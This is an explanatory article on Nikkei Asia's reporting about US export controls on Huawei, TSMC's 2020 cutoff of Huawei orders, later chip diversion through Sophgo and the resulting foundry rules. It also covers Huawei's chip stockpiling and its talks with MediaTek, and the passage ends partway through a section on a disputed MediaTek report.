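# Cheng Ting-Fang's reporting on US sanctions against Huawei and TSMC's shipment cutoff

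## Who reported the story, and what did the US rules require?

In 2019 and 2020 the US government used export controls to stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. TSMC is the largest foundry, meaning a company that makes chips designed by others. Huawei's chip design unit, HiSilicon, had no factories and relied on TSMC for its advanced chips. The US imposed the controls in three steps, in May 2019, May 2020 and August 2020. After each step, Huawei's suppliers had to work out what they could still sell and until when. Nikkei Asia (called Nikkei Asian Review until 2020), the English-language publication of the Japanese media company Nikkei, followed the process from Taiwan, where its reporters Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li cover the chip industry.

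Cheng is the publication's chief tech correspondent. She works mainly from Taipei, according to Terrapinn's *Ting-Fang Cheng* (2026), a conference organiser's speaker page, and covers semiconductors, hardware supply chains and how US-China tension affects both. Li has been a tech correspondent at the publication since March 2018 and has an extensive network in Greater China, according to the National Press Foundation's *Lauly Li*. That network matters because their supply-chain stories often rely on unnamed people at suppliers and customers. Someone at a chipmaker who discusses a customer's orders risks losing their job, so reporters probably could not get such details without offering anonymity. But readers cannot judge how much an unnamed source could have known, so they have to check the stories against what the companies confirmed or denied and what happened later.

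The prize closest to this subject is the 2020 award for explanatory reporting from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which went to a package on the unravelling of US–China ties. According to Grace Li's *Nikkei Asian Review wins 4 top prizes at SOPA awards* (2020), Cheng and Lauly Li wrote about Huawei's secret plan to beat the US clampdown for that package. The two also shared the 2022 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade with Kim Jaewon, a colleague in South Korea. Peel's *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize* (2022) lists three winning articles from December 2021 to July 2022. None is about the TSMC cutoff, but the first, by Cheng and Lauly Li, traced part of the trouble in the iPhone 13's supply chain to Chinese companies that had stockpiled chips in response to US sanctions. In 2025 the pair won SOPA's technology prize for a series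 that included a story on Huawei's support for little-known Chinese suppliers (Nikkei Asia, 2025).

### How a phone chip reaches Huawei

HiSilicon's engineers designed Huawei phone processors of that period in electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out, simulates and checks the billions of transistors on a modern chip. American companies, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the EDA market. HiSilicon sent the finished design to TSMC, which spent weeks processing the wafers in machines that deposit, etch and measure very thin layers of material. Many of these machines came from US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The chips were then tested and packaged, often by another company, and delivered to Huawei or to the firm that assembled its phones.

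The finished chip contains very little that is American, because the American software stays on HiSilicon's computers and the American machines stay in TSMC's factory. Whether US law applied to the chip therefore depended on whether the rules covered chips based on their contents or on the tools used to design and make them.

### May 2019: the Entity List and the de minimis rule

The Entity List names organisations that nobody may send items covered by US export controls without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces those controls, keeps the list. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2019) added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, from 16 May 2019. BIS said it reasonably believed that Huawei had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, and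 cited an indictment that accused the company of breaking US sanctions on Iran. Sellers now needed a licence to send these companies any item covered by the controls, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

That sounds total, but it applied only to items that US controls already reached. Anything of US origin qualified, wherever in the world it was. A foreign-made product qualified only if it met one of two tests:

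- **The de minimis rule** looks at content. It puts a foreign-made product under US controls if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, 25% for most sales to China.
- **The foreign direct product rule** looks at production. It puts a foreign-made product under US controls because US technology, software or equipment was behind it. In its older form it was narrow, and mainly covered products that the US controls for national security reasons, along with certain military and space items. An ordinary phone chip was not among them.

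HiSilicon was on the Entity List in June 2019, so TSMC needed a licence to ship it a phone processor if the chip was subject to US export controls. Under the de minimis rule, a chip that sold for $40, for example, would need a licence only if it contained more than $10 worth of controlled US content. The EDA software and factory machines used to design and make the chip did not count as content. TSMC read the rule the same way and kept shipping.

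### May 2020: chips made to Huawei's designs

A year later, BIS targeted the tools with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which took effect on 15 May 2020 and applied only to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. BIS applied the rule through a footnote to their Entity List entries. A seller needed a licence for any product that met the footnote's description if the seller knew it was destined for one of those companies.

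The *Export Administration Regulations* notice (2020), published in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of new rules, has two branches that match the two main links in the chip supply chain. Paragraph (a) covers things that Huawei produces or develops with specified US software or technology. BIS gives the example of a circuit design that a listed company draws up with EDA software. The rule put such a design under US controls even if Chinese engineers had done all the work in China.

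Paragraph (b) covers the chip, and sets two conditions that must both hold:

1. The factory abroad, or a major component of it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
2. The chip is the direct product of technology or software that Huawei produced or developed, which in practice means a HiSilicon design.

BIS drew the first condition broadly. A "major component" is any equipment essential to making the chip to the customer's specification, including testing equipment. A Dutch or Japanese machine counts if it is itself the direct product of the specified US technology. Paragraph (b) covers the chip even if paragraph (a) does not cover its design, so HiSilicon could not have avoided the rule by switching to non-US design software.

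The second condition limited the rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, places the change in Huawei's "contract manufacturing supply chain". That is roughly right, since the rule covered items Huawei had others make for it but not items that others designed and sold to anyone.

The rule also had a savings clause, which let some work already under way go ahead. It is easy to mistake this for a general grace period of four months, but its terms were tighter:

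- **Designs and other items under paragraph (a)** could proceed only if they were already on the dock, aboard a carrier or on their way on 15 May 2020, under an actual order.
- **Chips under paragraph (b)** could proceed without a licence if "production" had started before 15 May 2020 and they shipped by the deadline of 14 September 2020. Anything that had not left by midnight that day needed a licence.

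Whether the clause covered chips depended on when production started rather than when Huawei ordered them. If Huawei had ordered chips in April and TSMC had not begun work on them by 15 May, the clause did not cover them. One commenter later asked BIS to move the deadline to 15 November to fit a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused, replying that it had worked out the period with many producers and that no other producer had asked for a longer one.

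Now suppose that HiSilicon places a new order for the same processor in June 2020. The chip's US content is still below 25%, but meeting either test is enough to bring a product under US controls. The chip meets the test in the May 2020 rule because HiSilicon designed it, TSMC makes it on equipment that paragraph (b) covers, and TSMC knows where it is going. The savings clause does not apply because production starts after 15 May. TSMC therefore needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

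### August 2020: chips made to anyone's design

An obvious way around this was for Huawei to buy chips designed by another company, even if they were made in the same TSMC factory on the same machines. Some public comments on the May rule raised concerns of this kind. Other commenters complained that the rule was too hard to follow, because most chips combine design work from several companies and a supplier could not always tell whether Huawei had contributed. One wanted BIS to exempt products that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed.

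The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with both complaints by dropping the condition about Huawei's design, which made the rule simpler and much wider. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), effective on 17 August, kept the test for the factory but applied it to a chip "no matter from whose design". The seller needed a licence if it knew that the chip would go into, or help to make or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered. It also needed one if it knew that Huawei was a party to the deal, for instance as purchaser or end-user. *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a note by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, describes the new rule as capturing a wide range of commercial off-the-shelf products.

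In the same notice, BIS added 38 more affiliates, bringing the number of listed Huawei entities to 153, and clarified that the control covered unfinished as well as finished wafers. It ended a temporary licence that had let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running. It also rejected an industry association's request to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips made with 28-nanometre and coarser processes. Its main concession was to consider licence applications case by case if the product could support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level. It kept the presumption of denial for all other applications.

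The three rules applied differently to a standard MediaTek phone chip sold to Huawei in October 2020. MediaTek is a Taiwanese chip designer that also relies on foundries, and it sells the same models to many phone makers. Its chip was below the 25% threshold, so the de minimis rule did not apply. The May 2020 rule did not apply either, because Huawei had no part in the design. The August rule did apply, because Huawei was the purchaser and the foundry used equipment that the rule covered. This rule too had a savings clause, for chips on which production had started before 17 August, but that also expired on 14 September. MediaTek therefore needed a licence by October, and it applied for one. A licence for a 4G chip would have had some chance of approval, but one for a 5G chip would have had very little.

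### How BIS enforces the rules now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforces the August 2020 rule, now in section 734.9(e) of the export regulations, including against companies outside the phone-chip business. In June 2026 the German engineering group Bosch agreed to a penalty of $36,184,680 for 109 unlicensed sales to Huawei, half the sales' total value of about $72.4 million. *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists all 109 charges under section 764.2(a), the general ban on conduct that the regulations prohibit. The August 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule prohibited the sales. The first sale took place on 16 September 2020, two days after the savings clause expired.

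BIS did not classify the goods as sensitive. They were all EAR99, the residual class for items that the US control list does not name. Of the 109 sales, 103 were of small sensors for phones, wearable devices and cars, from the subsidiary Bosch Sensortec. The other six were of car security firmware and its updates, from the subsidiary ETAS. Bosch made parts for nine of the eleven sensor models in Germany, on machines from a non-US supplier, but the rules still covered these sensors because the machines were the direct product of US technology. More surprisingly, the rules also covered the firmware, because ETAS had tested each release on microcontrollers that were the product of US technology, and BIS treated these as a major component of the plant that produced the software.

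Bosch applied the wrong test. On 25 August 2020, eight days after the rule took effect, a compliance employee in Germany told managers that products with less than 25% US content needed no licence, provided that content was not of certain listed types. This reasoning follows the de minimis rule and would have been a reasonable starting point in 2019. Bosch Sensortec relied on the email for four years, during which a packaging and testing company, a machine supplier and several chipmakers sent letters or forms that should have raised doubts. For most of that time, the US team that advised Bosch on US export controls consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on the subject only part-time.

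Bosch eventually reported the violations itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, presents the settlement as both a warning and an example of how self-disclosure can benefit a company. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, as Paul Hastings' *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination* reports, but Bosch had to give up about $3.6 million in profits, which BIS credited against its penalty. Bosch had passed up earlier chances to stop at less cost. In June 2023, a prospective chip supplier told Bosch Sensortec about the $300 million penalty that BIS had imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate two months earlier, also over sales to Huawei. A Bosch compliance employee attributed the supplier's caution to "internal policy",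 and the sensor sales continued for another fifteen months.

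## When did TSMC stop supplying Huawei, and did the cutoff hold?

TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in May 2020 and says it has not supplied the company since mid-September of that year. Nikkei reported the halt in orders within days, and TSMC confirmed it two months later. The ban on direct sales seems to have held, but in 2023 and 2024 Huawei obtained large numbers of TSMC-made chips through another Chinese company. In late 2026 the US government was still changing its rules on how foundries check their customers.

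### May 2019: TSMC keeps shipping

On 23 May 2019, a week after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, TSMC said at its technology symposium in Hsinchu that it would keep supplying the company. Nikkei reported that TSMC had first consulted a leading US law firm, which it declined to name. Many other companies were pulling back. Arm, the British chip designer, had cut ties with Huawei, and Google, Intel and Qualcomm had restricted their business with it.

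TSMC's reasoning followed the de minimis rule. According to Business Standard's *TSMC to continue making chips for Huawei* (2019), which relayed Nikkei's story, TSMC accepted that the restrictions applied to intellectual property and materials used to develop chips, but said they did not apply to chipmaking equipment. The value of a circuit block licensed from a US company can count towards the rule's 25% threshold because the block becomes part of the chip's layout, while the value of an etching machine does not count because the machine stays in the factory.

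Business Standard describes the threshold as "25 per cent or more US technology", which makes the test sound broader than it was. Only controlled content in the chip counted, and TSMC concluded that the amount was low enough to ship without a licence. Outsiders could not easily check the calculation because it depended on prices and licensing terms that companies rarely publish. A year later, BIS wrote a new rule aimed at chipmaking tools. This is the best evidence that TSMC had read the earlier rule correctly, since BIS would hardly have needed a new one if the old rules had already covered the chips.

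TSMC also described the decision as routine. In *TSMC to continue supplying Huawei*, a Taipei Times report, Wang (2019) quoted company spokesperson Elizabeth Sun as expecting no "major changes in how we ship wafers" to Huawei. Sun based this on the due diligence that TSMC said it carried out on every product it exported. In 2019 that due diligence mainly had to establish what a chip contained, because the buyer was known, whereas five years later TSMC's problem was that it had not known where its chips were going.

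### The report of 18 May 2020

BIS announced its new rule on Friday 15 May 2020. TSMC said the same day that it was following the change closely. By Monday, Nikkei had reported, citing multiple unnamed sources, that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei. The story ran well before TSMC publicly commented on those orders.

Telecompaper's *TSMC halts new orders from Huawei* (2020) gives the fullest summary of Nikkei's report. Nikkei's sources said TSMC was halting new orders from Huawei to comply with the US rule. One of them called it a "difficult decision" because Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer. Nikkei put Huawei's share of TSMC's annual revenue at 15–20%, behind only Apple's. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020), published two months later, gives 14% for 2019, so Nikkei's range was either a little high or referred to a later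 period.

Huawei depended on TSMC more than TSMC depended on Huawei. TSMC made the processors for Huawei's flagship phones, and SiliconANGLE's *TSMC stops taking new chip orders from Huawei after US restrictions* (2020) notes that Nikkei also listed artificial intelligence and networking processors. The halt therefore threatened Huawei's phones, network equipment and AI business. In a statement that day, Huawei called the US rule "arbitrary and pernicious" and warned that it would affect networks in more than 170 countries.

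Nikkei's account of which orders could still go ahead was less exact than the rest of the story. The South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip maker TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions*, a Reuters report, says that orders TSMC took before the ban and orders already in production could both proceed if the chips shipped before mid-September. Telecompaper's summary has the same two groups, so the wording probably comes from Nikkei and not from an error in one retelling.

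According to Nikkei, TSMC could still make and deliver chips it had not yet started, as long as Huawei had ordered them before the ban. The savings clause, however, exempted only chips already in production, regardless of when Huawei had ordered them. *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, interprets the clause the same way.

The gap between Nikkei's story and the rule may have been smaller in practice than it looks. The Federal Register notice puts "production" in quotation marks because it is a term the export regulations define, and the definition includes product engineering as well as manufacture. TSMC could perhaps have argued that it had started production of some orders before it processed any wafers. But an order that TSMC had accepted and not started work on by 15 May did not qualify. Three days after a complicated rule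 came out, Nikkei's sources may have been describing what TSMC hoped to deliver, or "taken before the ban" may have been shorthand for work in progress. Either way, a reader who relied on the story would have overestimated how many chips Huawei could still get.

TSMC did not confirm any of this at the time. It told Reuters that it did not disclose order details and that Nikkei's report was "purely market rumour". Huawei declined to comment. TSMC's reply did not dispute any particular fact, though it sounds like a denial. Disputing the facts would have been difficult, given what TSMC told investors in July.

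### What TSMC confirmed in July

On TSMC's quarterly results call on 16 July 2020, an analyst asked whether the company would have any sales to Huawei in the fourth quarter. TSMC replied that it had accepted no "new orders or production starts" from Huawei since 15 May and that, under the rules at the time, it did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after 14 September (*Q2 2020 Earnings Call*, 2020).

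The transcript by the data company FactSet attributes the answer to Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, but Caixin and Nikkei both attribute it to the chairman, Mark Liu, who was hosting the question-and-answer session. An error in the transcript seems more likely than the same mistake by two news organisations, and either man would have been speaking for the company.

Nikkei presented the July statement as confirmation of its May report, and the statement did confirm the main point. TSMC had stopped taking orders when Nikkei said it had, and Nikkei had given the correct delivery deadline. But the statement does not support Nikkei's description of the exempt orders. The version of the quotation that Caixin and Nikkei printed lacks the words "production starts", which are the part that matches the savings clause. If TSMC began no production for Huawei after 15 May, it cannot have then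 made chips for older orders that were still in the queue.

The statement also left open whether the cutoff would be permanent. Caixin noted that Liu did not say whether TSMC would apply for a licence to keep supplying Huawei. The company was waiting to see whether BIS would change the rule, since the public comment period had closed only two days earlier. The plan it had announced therefore depended on the rules staying the same. In August, BIS made them stricter.

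In October 2024 TSMC stated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. If that is accurate, TSMC never shipped anything to Huawei under a licence, though the statement does not show whether it applied for one.

### TSMC-made chips in Huawei's AI processors

TSMC made that statement because TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart to see who made the components, had found an advanced TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, gives the timeline. On 11 October 2024, according to an unnamed Taiwanese official, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for one customer had ended up with Huawei. It halted shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. Bloomberg reported TechInsights' finding on 22 October,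 and TSMC issued its statement the next day.

Huawei responded that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" after the 2020 changes to the US rules took effect. Both companies' statements could be true in a narrow sense if a third party ordered the chips and passed them on, which appears to be what happened. Nover's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China* identifies the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and reports that TSMC cut it off. Taiwan's economic ministry did not name the customer but described it as an old client of TSMC's from before the 2020 deadline. That history may well have made its orders less suspicious than a newcomer's.

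The most detailed public description by a US official body is in a letter of 6 August 2026 from the House Select Committee on China (2026), signed by its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. He wrote that Sophgo, which he called a front company for Huawei, ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. He valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and said Huawei obtained millions of dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) in 2023 and 2024. Both figures are estimates from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, not the result of a government audit. Alper, who covered the letter for Reuters, wrote only that Sophgo had chips made at TSMC that were later found in processors marketed by Huawei.

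If the estimate is roughly right, this was a large failure. The die was the main computing component of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, the kind of advanced processor that the controls were meant to keep from the company. The letter dates the discovery in both models to October 2024, but the teardown of the 910C came in October 2025. The later find is not good evidence of a second leak, because Moolenaar describes a single TSMC-made component used in both models, and Huawei could have kept dies delivered before October 2024 and packaged them afterwards.

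### The US investigation

In October 2024 TSMC said it was not aware of being under investigation. Moolenaar wrote that by August 2026 the company faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. The case was apparently still unresolved, and neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department responded when Alper asked for comment.

The $1 billion figure looks like an upper limit. US law generally caps civil penalties for export violations at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and twice $500 million is $1 billion. BIS accepted far less from Bosch, which reported its own violations and settled for half the value of its sales. TSMC also went to the authorities, but its chips were much more sensitive than Bosch's sensors.

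The August 2020 rule requires a licence when the seller knows that a chip is going into a Huawei product, and Sophgo seems to have concealed this from TSMC. But the regulations define knowledge broadly. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS can infer it from conscious disregard of known facts or from "willful avoidance of facts". TSMC would therefore need to show more than that its customer had lied. BIS could ask whether the design, the size of the orders or the customer's history should have made TSMC suspicious, and whether TSMC looked into them.

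### How far must a foundry check its customers?

Washington first responded with an order to TSMC. Nover reports that in November 2024 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips that can power AI models and are made with 7-nanometre or finer processes. The order took effect on 11 November, a month after TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo.

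In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), better known as the foundry due diligence rule. Before it, Moolenaar argued, a front company could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. The rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 14- or 16-nanometre process or finer was a restricted AI chip that needed a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the rule also covers the outside companies that package and test chips. This makes sense because packaging is when a manufacturer joins a bare die to the fast memory that AI processors need.

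One of the three ways a foundry could overcome the presumption was to make chips for a designer that BIS had approved in advance. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek but no mainland Chinese company. A foundry could also rely on technical checks of the chip itself, which still allowed it to supply Chinese designers whose products fell below the limits for AI chips.

The rule's worldwide licence requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure from the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so a foundry could argue that the licence requirement had lapsed too, at least for designers outside China. Moolenaar asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, to rule out that interpretation. BIS could either issue guidance that the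 requirement still applied or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write the requirement into a separate provision.

Even the committee was inconsistent about the legal position, so a compliance officer at a foundry could reasonably have been unsure of it. The background note in *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release about the letter, states that the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, but the letter itself proposes rescission as something BIS could still do.

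There is a good case that the foundry rule was still in force. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval to 31 December, which would have been pointless if it thought the rule no longer applied. Moolenaar himself wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. BIS had also issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that restrictions on companies with headquarters in China still applied.

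That guidance weakens Moolenaar's use of the Sophgo case. The letter describes Sophgo as a Chinese firm but asks BIS to close a gap that concerns designers outside China. The worry is still reasonable, because anyone setting up a front company after the Sophgo affair would have a strong reason to register it abroad. Alper reports that Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, co-wrote a letter in June urging the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas units of Chinese companies.

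The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, when it released an interim rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The rule also changed what foundries could do for Chinese designers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says TSMC can no longer use technical checks to clear advanced chips for affected Chinese customers. Since 19 November, TSMC has had to presume that US controls cover those chips, and the customer needs a licence unless an exception applies.

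Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below. Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Much as it had in May 2020, TSMC said that it would comply with the rules and that it did not comment on "market rumours".

Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. This is surprising given the November 2024 order, though the technical checks may explain it if the chips fell below the limits. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer checks on a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the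 United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

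## How did Huawei stockpile chips and look for other suppliers?

Huawei started stockpiling parts in late 2018, about six months before BIS put it on the Entity List. It bought American chips for servers and base stations, received extra TSMC-made chips of its own design until the September 2020 deadline, and asked other chip designers for phone processors. The stockpile protected its network equipment business much better than its phone business. Nikkei reported the stockpiling early and was broadly right, but it misread the one large figure that Huawei published and had to amend a story about MediaTek.

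### May 2019: a year's stock of crucial parts

The first report, *Huawei stockpiled 12 months of parts ahead of US ban* (Cheng, Li and Liu, 2019), appeared on 17 May 2019, the day after Huawei's listing took effect. It said Huawei had told suppliers six months earlier that it wanted a year's stock of crucial components.

Huawei aimed to stockpile a year's supply of crucial parts, but how much it held depended on the risk, so the headline overstates the story. According to several unnamed sources, it had between six months' and more than a year's supply of parts that might fall under export controls. It had at least three months' supply of less important parts. Besides chips, it bought optical parts and passive components (simple parts such as capacitors).

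Huawei was also looking for more suppliers outside the United States. A source with direct knowledge of the plan told Cheng and colleagues that the company had previously bought each electronic component from the world's top one or two makers and now wanted three or four.

### May 2020: Intel and Xilinx chips

A year later, on 28 May 2020, Nikkei Asian Review's *Huawei builds up 2-year reserve of 'most important' US chips* reported that Huawei had one and a half to two years' supply of two types of American chip. These were Intel's central processors for servers, which Huawei needed for its cloud business, and Xilinx's field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which it used in base stations. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. An executive at a Huawei supplier said that even HiSilicon could not design chips to match Xilinx's.

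Nikkei's sources said the buying began at the end of 2018, soon after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. The 2019 story put the start of Huawei's preparations more than six months before mid-May, which would be a few weeks before the arrest on 1 December, but the two stories may refer to different parts. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020) points out that Huawei had reason to worry before the arrest, because the US had already imposed sanctions on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in 2018.

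After May 2019, Huawei could not buy directly from American companies without special approval. According to Nikkei, it bought through distributors and traders instead, or asked its own suppliers to buy chips for it. It paid far more than the normal price and got standard versions without technical support. Those sellers also needed a licence. Huawei still bought $18.7 billion worth of goods from the United States in 2019, according to Guo Ping, one of its rotating chairmen.

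One source gave the example of memory chips, which Huawei was also storing. If Huawei needed 100 units a month, it would order 150 and keep the rest. At that rate, eighteen months of buying would produce a nine-month reserve. To build up one and a half to two years' supply of Intel and Xilinx chips between late 2018 and May 2020, Huawei would have had to buy at least twice what it was using. That is possible, particularly if it did much of the buying before May 2019, but it is a big claim to rest on unnamed sources. Huawei declined to comment, and Intel and Xilinx spoke only about complying with US rules.

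### What the 167.4 billion yuan covers

On 18 May 2020 Guo told analysts that Huawei's inventory had reached 167.4 billion yuan in 2019, up 73.4%, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei's inventory soars 73.4 percent to 167.4 billion yuan* (2020). Nikkei included the figure in its story, called it Huawei's first public confirmation of the stockpiling, and wrote that the company had "spent" the sum, about $23.45 billion, on chips, components and materials during the year.

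That was a mistake, because Huawei's *Annual Report 2019* gives 167.4 billion yuan as the balance of "inventories and other contract costs" on 31 December 2019. This is what the whole group held that day, not what it bought over a year. Inventories normally include finished and half-built products as well as parts, so the chips alone must have been worth less.

The increase in inventories is a better measure of stockpiling than the total. The balance at the end of 2018 was 96.5 billion yuan, so Huawei added about 70.8 billion in 2019, or roughly $10 billion at Nikkei's exchange rate. Some of that was ordinary growth, because revenue rose by 19.1% that year. If inventories had risen at the same pace, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan. The remaining 52 billion yuan, around $7.3 billion, is a rough estimate of the extra stock, and is less than a third of the sum Nikkei reported.

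The accounts also show that Huawei cannot have held a year's supply of everything. Cheng and her colleagues put its annual procurement at around $67 billion, so an inventory of $23.45 billion was worth about four months of purchases. That fits the body of their 2019 story, which described a reserve of risky parts that would last a long time and a shorter supply of the rest.

### Why some chips store better than others

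Stockpiled chips lose value mainly because competitors move on to better ones, and how quickly this happens depends on the product. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research group Gartner, told Caixin that base stations usually have a longer replacement cycle than phones. It therefore makes sense to store chips for them. FPGAs are also suited to stockpiling because engineers can reprogram them when their needs change. Nikkei's source similarly said that makers upgrade memory chips less often than processors.

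Phone processors are the hardest chips to stockpile. Huawei planned to use a new 5-nanometre processor in the Mate 40, its flagship phone due in late 2020. TSMC only began making 5-nanometre chips that year, so Huawei could not have stockpiled the processor in 2019. It could stockpile older models, but a premium phone with last year's processor is a weaker product.

Even the longer-lived chips would not keep Huawei competitive indefinitely. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nikkei that chipmakers constantly redesign the kinds of chips the US was targeting, and that Huawei's network and cloud businesses depended on the latest technology.

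### What other evidence supports the reports?

Caixin's June 2020 estimate was much shorter than Nikkei's two years, but it was for different chips. Analysts told Caixin that Huawei had ordered more chips of its own design and had enough to last at least until the end of 2020. Two weeks earlier, Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, had given Nikkei the same date for phone processors. Pu's estimate and Caixin's may not be fully independent, since analysts who follow the same supply chain often talk to the same companies.

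The best evidence on base stations is a Bloomberg report carried by The Nation Thailand, *Huawei out-hustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G* (October 2020). It says that in late 2019 TSMC started increasing output of Tiangang, the 7-nanometre communications chip at the centre of Huawei's 5G base stations. TSMC shipped more than two million of the chips before the September deadline, according to a person familiar with the matter, and the orders were so large that TSMC's executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Bloomberg concluded that Huawei could supply Chinese carriers through at least 2021.

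That conclusion is plausible. Chinese carriers had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei had won more than half of the 2020 orders. If it supplied around 375,000 stations a year, two million chips would last more than five years at one chip per station, or a little under two years at three. Shortages of lesser components could still cause trouble. Bloomberg's sources said that less sophisticated local substitutes might raise power consumption, and that Huawei had promised to pay carriers for part of the extra electricity.

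HiSilicon's sales also grew by 49% in the first half of 2020 from a year earlier, compared with 5% for the industry. That made it the world's tenth-largest chip supplier, up six places, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights in Nikkei Asia's *HiSilicon's rise as major chip supplier threatened by US sanctions*. More than 90% of its sales were to Huawei, so the ranking reflects how many chips Huawei was taking from its own design unit.

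Nikkei thought stockpiling was probably an important reason for the rise in HiSilicon's sales. But Huawei had also been replacing American chips in its products with HiSilicon's, which would raise those sales without adding to its stockpile. TechPowerUp reported that HiSilicon already ranked tenth in the first quarter, so a last-minute rush after the May rule cannot fully explain the rise.

### The talks with MediaTek and UNISOC

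Huawei needed another source of phone processors for when its own ran out. On 22 May 2020, a week after BIS announced the rule on Huawei-designed chips, Nikkei Asia's *Huawei turns to mobile chip rivals to beat US pressure* reported that Huawei was in talks with two of HiSilicon's competitors, MediaTek and UNISOC. UNISOC was a smaller Chinese designer that mostly supplied processors for cheap phones.

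MediaTek already sold Huawei processors for its cheaper 4G phones. Huawei now wanted 5G chips for mid-range and more expensive models, and one source said Huawei had asked for three times its usual volume. MediaTek was still working out whether it had enough staff to support the order. Even that volume would not have replaced HiSilicon's chips. According to GF Securities, Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019 and used its own processors in 75% of them, or about 180 million. Other designers supplied chips for the remaining 60 million or so, and tripling that supply would have covered only 120 million more phones.

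The plan was legal under the May rule. Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had said publicly in March that the company could turn to these two suppliers if the US cut off its foundries. MediaTek declined to comment to Nikkei but told a Chinese news site that it had good long-term relationships with many phone makers, according to CnTechPost's *MediaTek responds to report of its co-op with Huawei on chips* (2020). Two days after Nikkei's story, the head of Huawei's Honor phone brand told Caixin that the company would work with MediaTek.

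Analysts told Caixin that MediaTek's chips were at least a year behind HiSilicon's, and buying them would leave Huawei with the same processors as competitors such as Oppo and Xiaomi. Washington might also change the rules again. Akin Gump's *Nikkei Asian Review Quotes Kevin Wolf on Huawei's Efforts* (2020) reports that Wolf, one of the firm's trade lawyers, told Nikkei he knew of no effort to control such sales yet, but that the government might look for a way if they undermined its restrictions on Huawei. BIS restricted them in August, and MediaTek had applied for a licence by the end of the month, according to Taipei Times (2020).

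### The disputed MediaTek report

In a follow-up on 1 June 2020, Nikkei reported that Huawei was discussing buying TSMC-made chips through MediaTek. MediaTek denied this the next day. Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that the company said it was not involved in any arrangement to get Huawei chips from TSMC in breach of US sanctions. MediaTek also threatened legal action if Nikkei did not correct the story, according to Gizchina's *MediaTek denies claim that Huawei will purchase TSMC chips through it*.

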